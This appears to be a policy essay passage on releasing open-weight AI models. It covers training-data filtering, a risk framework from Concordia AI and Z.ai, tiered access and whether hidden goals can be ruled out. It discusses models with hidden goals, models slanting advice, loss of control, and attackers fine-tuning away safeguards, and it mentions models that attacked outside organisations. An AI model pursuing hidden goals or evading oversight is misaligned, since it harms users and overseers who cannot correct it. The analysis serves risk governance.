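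Filtering had less encouraging results at OpenAI, which removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This may not conflict with the more encouraging result, since a model can learn plenty from half of a large dataset. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

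Later research has mostly supported filtering, though on small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, because deleting whole documents also removes harmless text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving such proteins but not at others. The models ranged from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, and filtering tended to affect the larger ones more. This is reassuring, because larger models might have been better at filling gaps in their training data.

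*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by pushing a model away from medical knowledge during its original training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. The study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and nobody has shown that the advantage would be as large in a model hundreds of times bigger.

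Filtering training data is unlikely to prevent hidden goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A hidden goal is also a tendency, and a developer that doesn't know what the goal is can't tell which documents to remove. The goal may not have come from particular documents at all.

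### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a procedure for deciding whether to release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to open models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match those of the best models.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Developers have little control over where a model runs or who misuses it once they publish the weights, so a published model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Tse and colleagues treat a worst-case test like OpenAI's as necessary because developers should measure that capability after simulating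 an attacker who modifies the model.

The result places a model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation, and should watch for reports of harm.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or keep it hosted while considering whether to publish.
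- **Red:** The model has crossed a "red line", meaning that it could lead to an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

The yellow zone differs most from the rules for hosted models. A company hosting a model in that zone could check customers' identities and filter their requests, but neither measure works once the weights are published. As an example of the alternative, Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai let vetted security partners test before widening access and finally publishing the weights. Z.ai chose both the testers and the two-week delay, which shows how much the framework leaves to the developer. The framework also doesn't specify how much lower the threshold for open models should be. Z.ai helped to write the framework and has a commercial interest in where that threshold is set.

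### Should the framework have left out loss of control?

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it, could happen if, for example, the system had a hidden goal. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights raises this risk more than hosting the model does. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

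The omission is only partial. The red lines, which come from an earlier framework, include loss of control, so a model that crossed one would presumably still be in the red zone. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning for signs of deception. But they don't say how much stricter a developer should be about a possible hidden goal when the weights will be public.

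Publishing a model rules out a full recall, and in the break-even example, losing a perfect recall cut the acceptable chance of a flaw from 17% to 1%. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for misuse, setting lower thresholds for open models because developers lose their controls after release, without waiting for evidence of how many crimes this causes. The same loss of control seems a sufficient reason to be stricter about hidden goals, even though publishing a model doesn't give it one.

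The kind of evidence they want would also be hard to collect. They acknowledge that methods for monitoring published models are underdeveloped, so a lack of reported cases may mean only that nobody could detect them.

A better defence of their decision is that the extra risk from publication is uncertain, and possibly small for a sudden disaster. Being able to recall a model helps little if the worst harm comes suddenly, so the two kinds of release would then be almost equally dangerous. The models known to have attacked outside organisations were OpenAI's and Anthropic's, running on systems that those companies controlled. Published weights also give independent researchers a chance to find a hidden goal in a model. This defence is much less convincing for a goal that does its damage gradually, such as slanting advice for years.

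### Releasing more to people who can be trusted

The zones don't settle what a developer should do with a model that is useful to researchers but too dangerous to release to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access, in which a model can be released more openly if its developer has demonstrated more safety. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox" without obtaining its weights.

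They compare this with UK Biobank, which holds health data from volunteers and shares it only with approved researchers who must keep it secure. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers could support their claims with safety cases like those some engineers want for aircraft software.

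Verified downloads reduce misuse only while every recipient keeps the weights secure. If 1,000 researchers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing control of their copy in a given year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 63%. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online about a week later. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox is much safer, though it may not allow every kind of research.

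The tiers could also help with hidden goals, because vetted researchers could inspect a model before the public received it. If they found a hidden goal, the developer could contact everyone who had a copy, which is impossible after an open release. If they found nothing, the model could still have a hidden goal that the audit missed. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

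### The case against a stricter standard

Many people think that requirements like these would do more harm than good. One of their arguments is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. If criminals can already download a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, refusing to publish another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of the new model. A regulator that counts all the harm a model could do, including harm that would happen without it, will overestimate the benefit of blocking its release.

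Refusing to allow publication can also harm safety. NTIA notes that restrictions could slow research into how models work and how to make them more secure, and could push talent and investment into more permissive countries. University researchers depend heavily on open models because companies now do most of the leading research. Restrictions also face a legal objection in the United States. Some courts have treated computer code as protected speech, and some commenters argued to NTIA that the same protection covers model weights, although other lawyers disagree.

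Requirements could also concentrate power. If only a few companies can meet them, everyone else will depend on models that those companies can inspect, alter or withdraw. A hosted model with a hidden goal of favouring its provider's interests could influence hundreds of millions of people, and outsiders would not have the weights to examine.

Buytaert, who founded Drupal, free software for building websites, wanted something like an FDA for software more than ten years ago. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he writes that he now thinks cars are a better model. Governments set safety standards for car manufacturers and separately license drivers. Many US states also hold bars liable for serving visibly drunk customers who then hurt someone. He would similarly make AI developers responsible for testing, the companies that build products responsible for what a model is allowed to do,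 and users responsible for deliberate misuse.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only on extraordinary evidence. The government would need clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe, such as mass casualties, much easier to cause than existing tools do. It would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move the model to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

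More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied wanting a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or hosted. Buytaert also expects developers to test their models, and the two differ mainly over what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

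### Replies to the case against

Inconclusive results are likely to be common. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." If a government needs clear evidence of danger before it can act, every danger that the tests miss will reach the public. Buytaert's rule is reasonable for products that can be withdrawn, but if a product can't be recalled, the public stays exposed to those dangers.

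Marginal risks can also add up. Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If the best open model scores 40 and human experts score 80, eight releases could bring open models to the experts' level. Wallace and colleagues warned of this when they published their results for gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

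A fixed limit wouldn't rise with each release, but it would be less effective if some developers ignored it. Once a Chinese company has published a model that scores 60, stopping an American company from publishing a similar one achieves little. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of what refusing one release would accomplish, while a fixed limit is a better basis for a rule that all developers follow. Which one a government should use depends largely on whether it can get other countries to cooperate.

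Even comparing a model with existing ones can be hard. Zhang notes that the comparison requires an agreed baseline, and people may disagree about whether that should be the best open model, the best hosted model or an internet search. A hosted model is a doubtful baseline for misuse, since its provider can close a criminal's account.

The argument from marginal risk is also much weaker for hidden goals than for misuse. An existing open model may give criminals the same help as a new one, but it won't usually contain the same hidden goal. If a hospital replaces a sound model with an equally capable one that has a hidden goal, all the resulting harm is new. The exception is a new model that inherits its goal from a base model already in wide use.

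The arguments about research and concentrated power are stronger here. They are reasons to make the requirements affordable for small developers and to exempt models that clearly lack dangerous abilities. They don't show that developers should be free to publish the world's most capable models without a worst-case test.

### Could a developer ever show that a model has no hidden goals?

No existing procedure meets the no-hidden-goals standard. A future method might identify a model's goals directly from its weights. Its inventors would have to show that it found every goal, including kinds that nobody had planted as a test. They would also need a precise definition of a hidden goal, since a model can have habits and preferences that are hard to classify. Even then, the result would apply only to the original file, and retraining could introduce a new goal.

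A limit on capability is more practical. The developer would have to show that its model could not give substantial help with certain severe harms, such as a biological attack, even after experts had trained it for that purpose. If the model lacked the ability, its goals would matter much less for those harms. The developer would still have to prove a negative, but testers know which ability to look for and can train the model to show it.

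The limit still needs a safety margin, because attackers may be more skilled than the testers or may later invent better methods. Tse and colleagues' lower threshold for open models provides one in principle. The margin would also have to account for documents and software an attacker could add, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well when somebody supplied the missing information.

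Capability limits will become harder to use as models improve. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out its next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". If open models reach that level, a regulator that relied on a capability limit would have to stop developers from publishing them. In practice, the no-hidden-goals standard would block those models and every weaker one, because no developer can meet it.

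A capability limit also doesn't stop a model from pursuing goals that require only ordinary abilities. For example, a model can slant its advice on foreign policy without being able to hack anything. For models below the limit, a regulator could require a period of hosted use and independent audits with access to the training data, then openly accept the remaining risk, as drug regulators do. Accepting that risk would be harder to justify for a model that advised governments or millions of voters, because a small slant could have large effects.

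The limit can change over time, because Tse and colleagues let it depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack. If laboratories that make DNA to order screened every request, for example, a model that knew more about viruses might become safe enough to publish. A developer could keep the weights private until then. If it published them too early, it could only hope that the defences improved in time.
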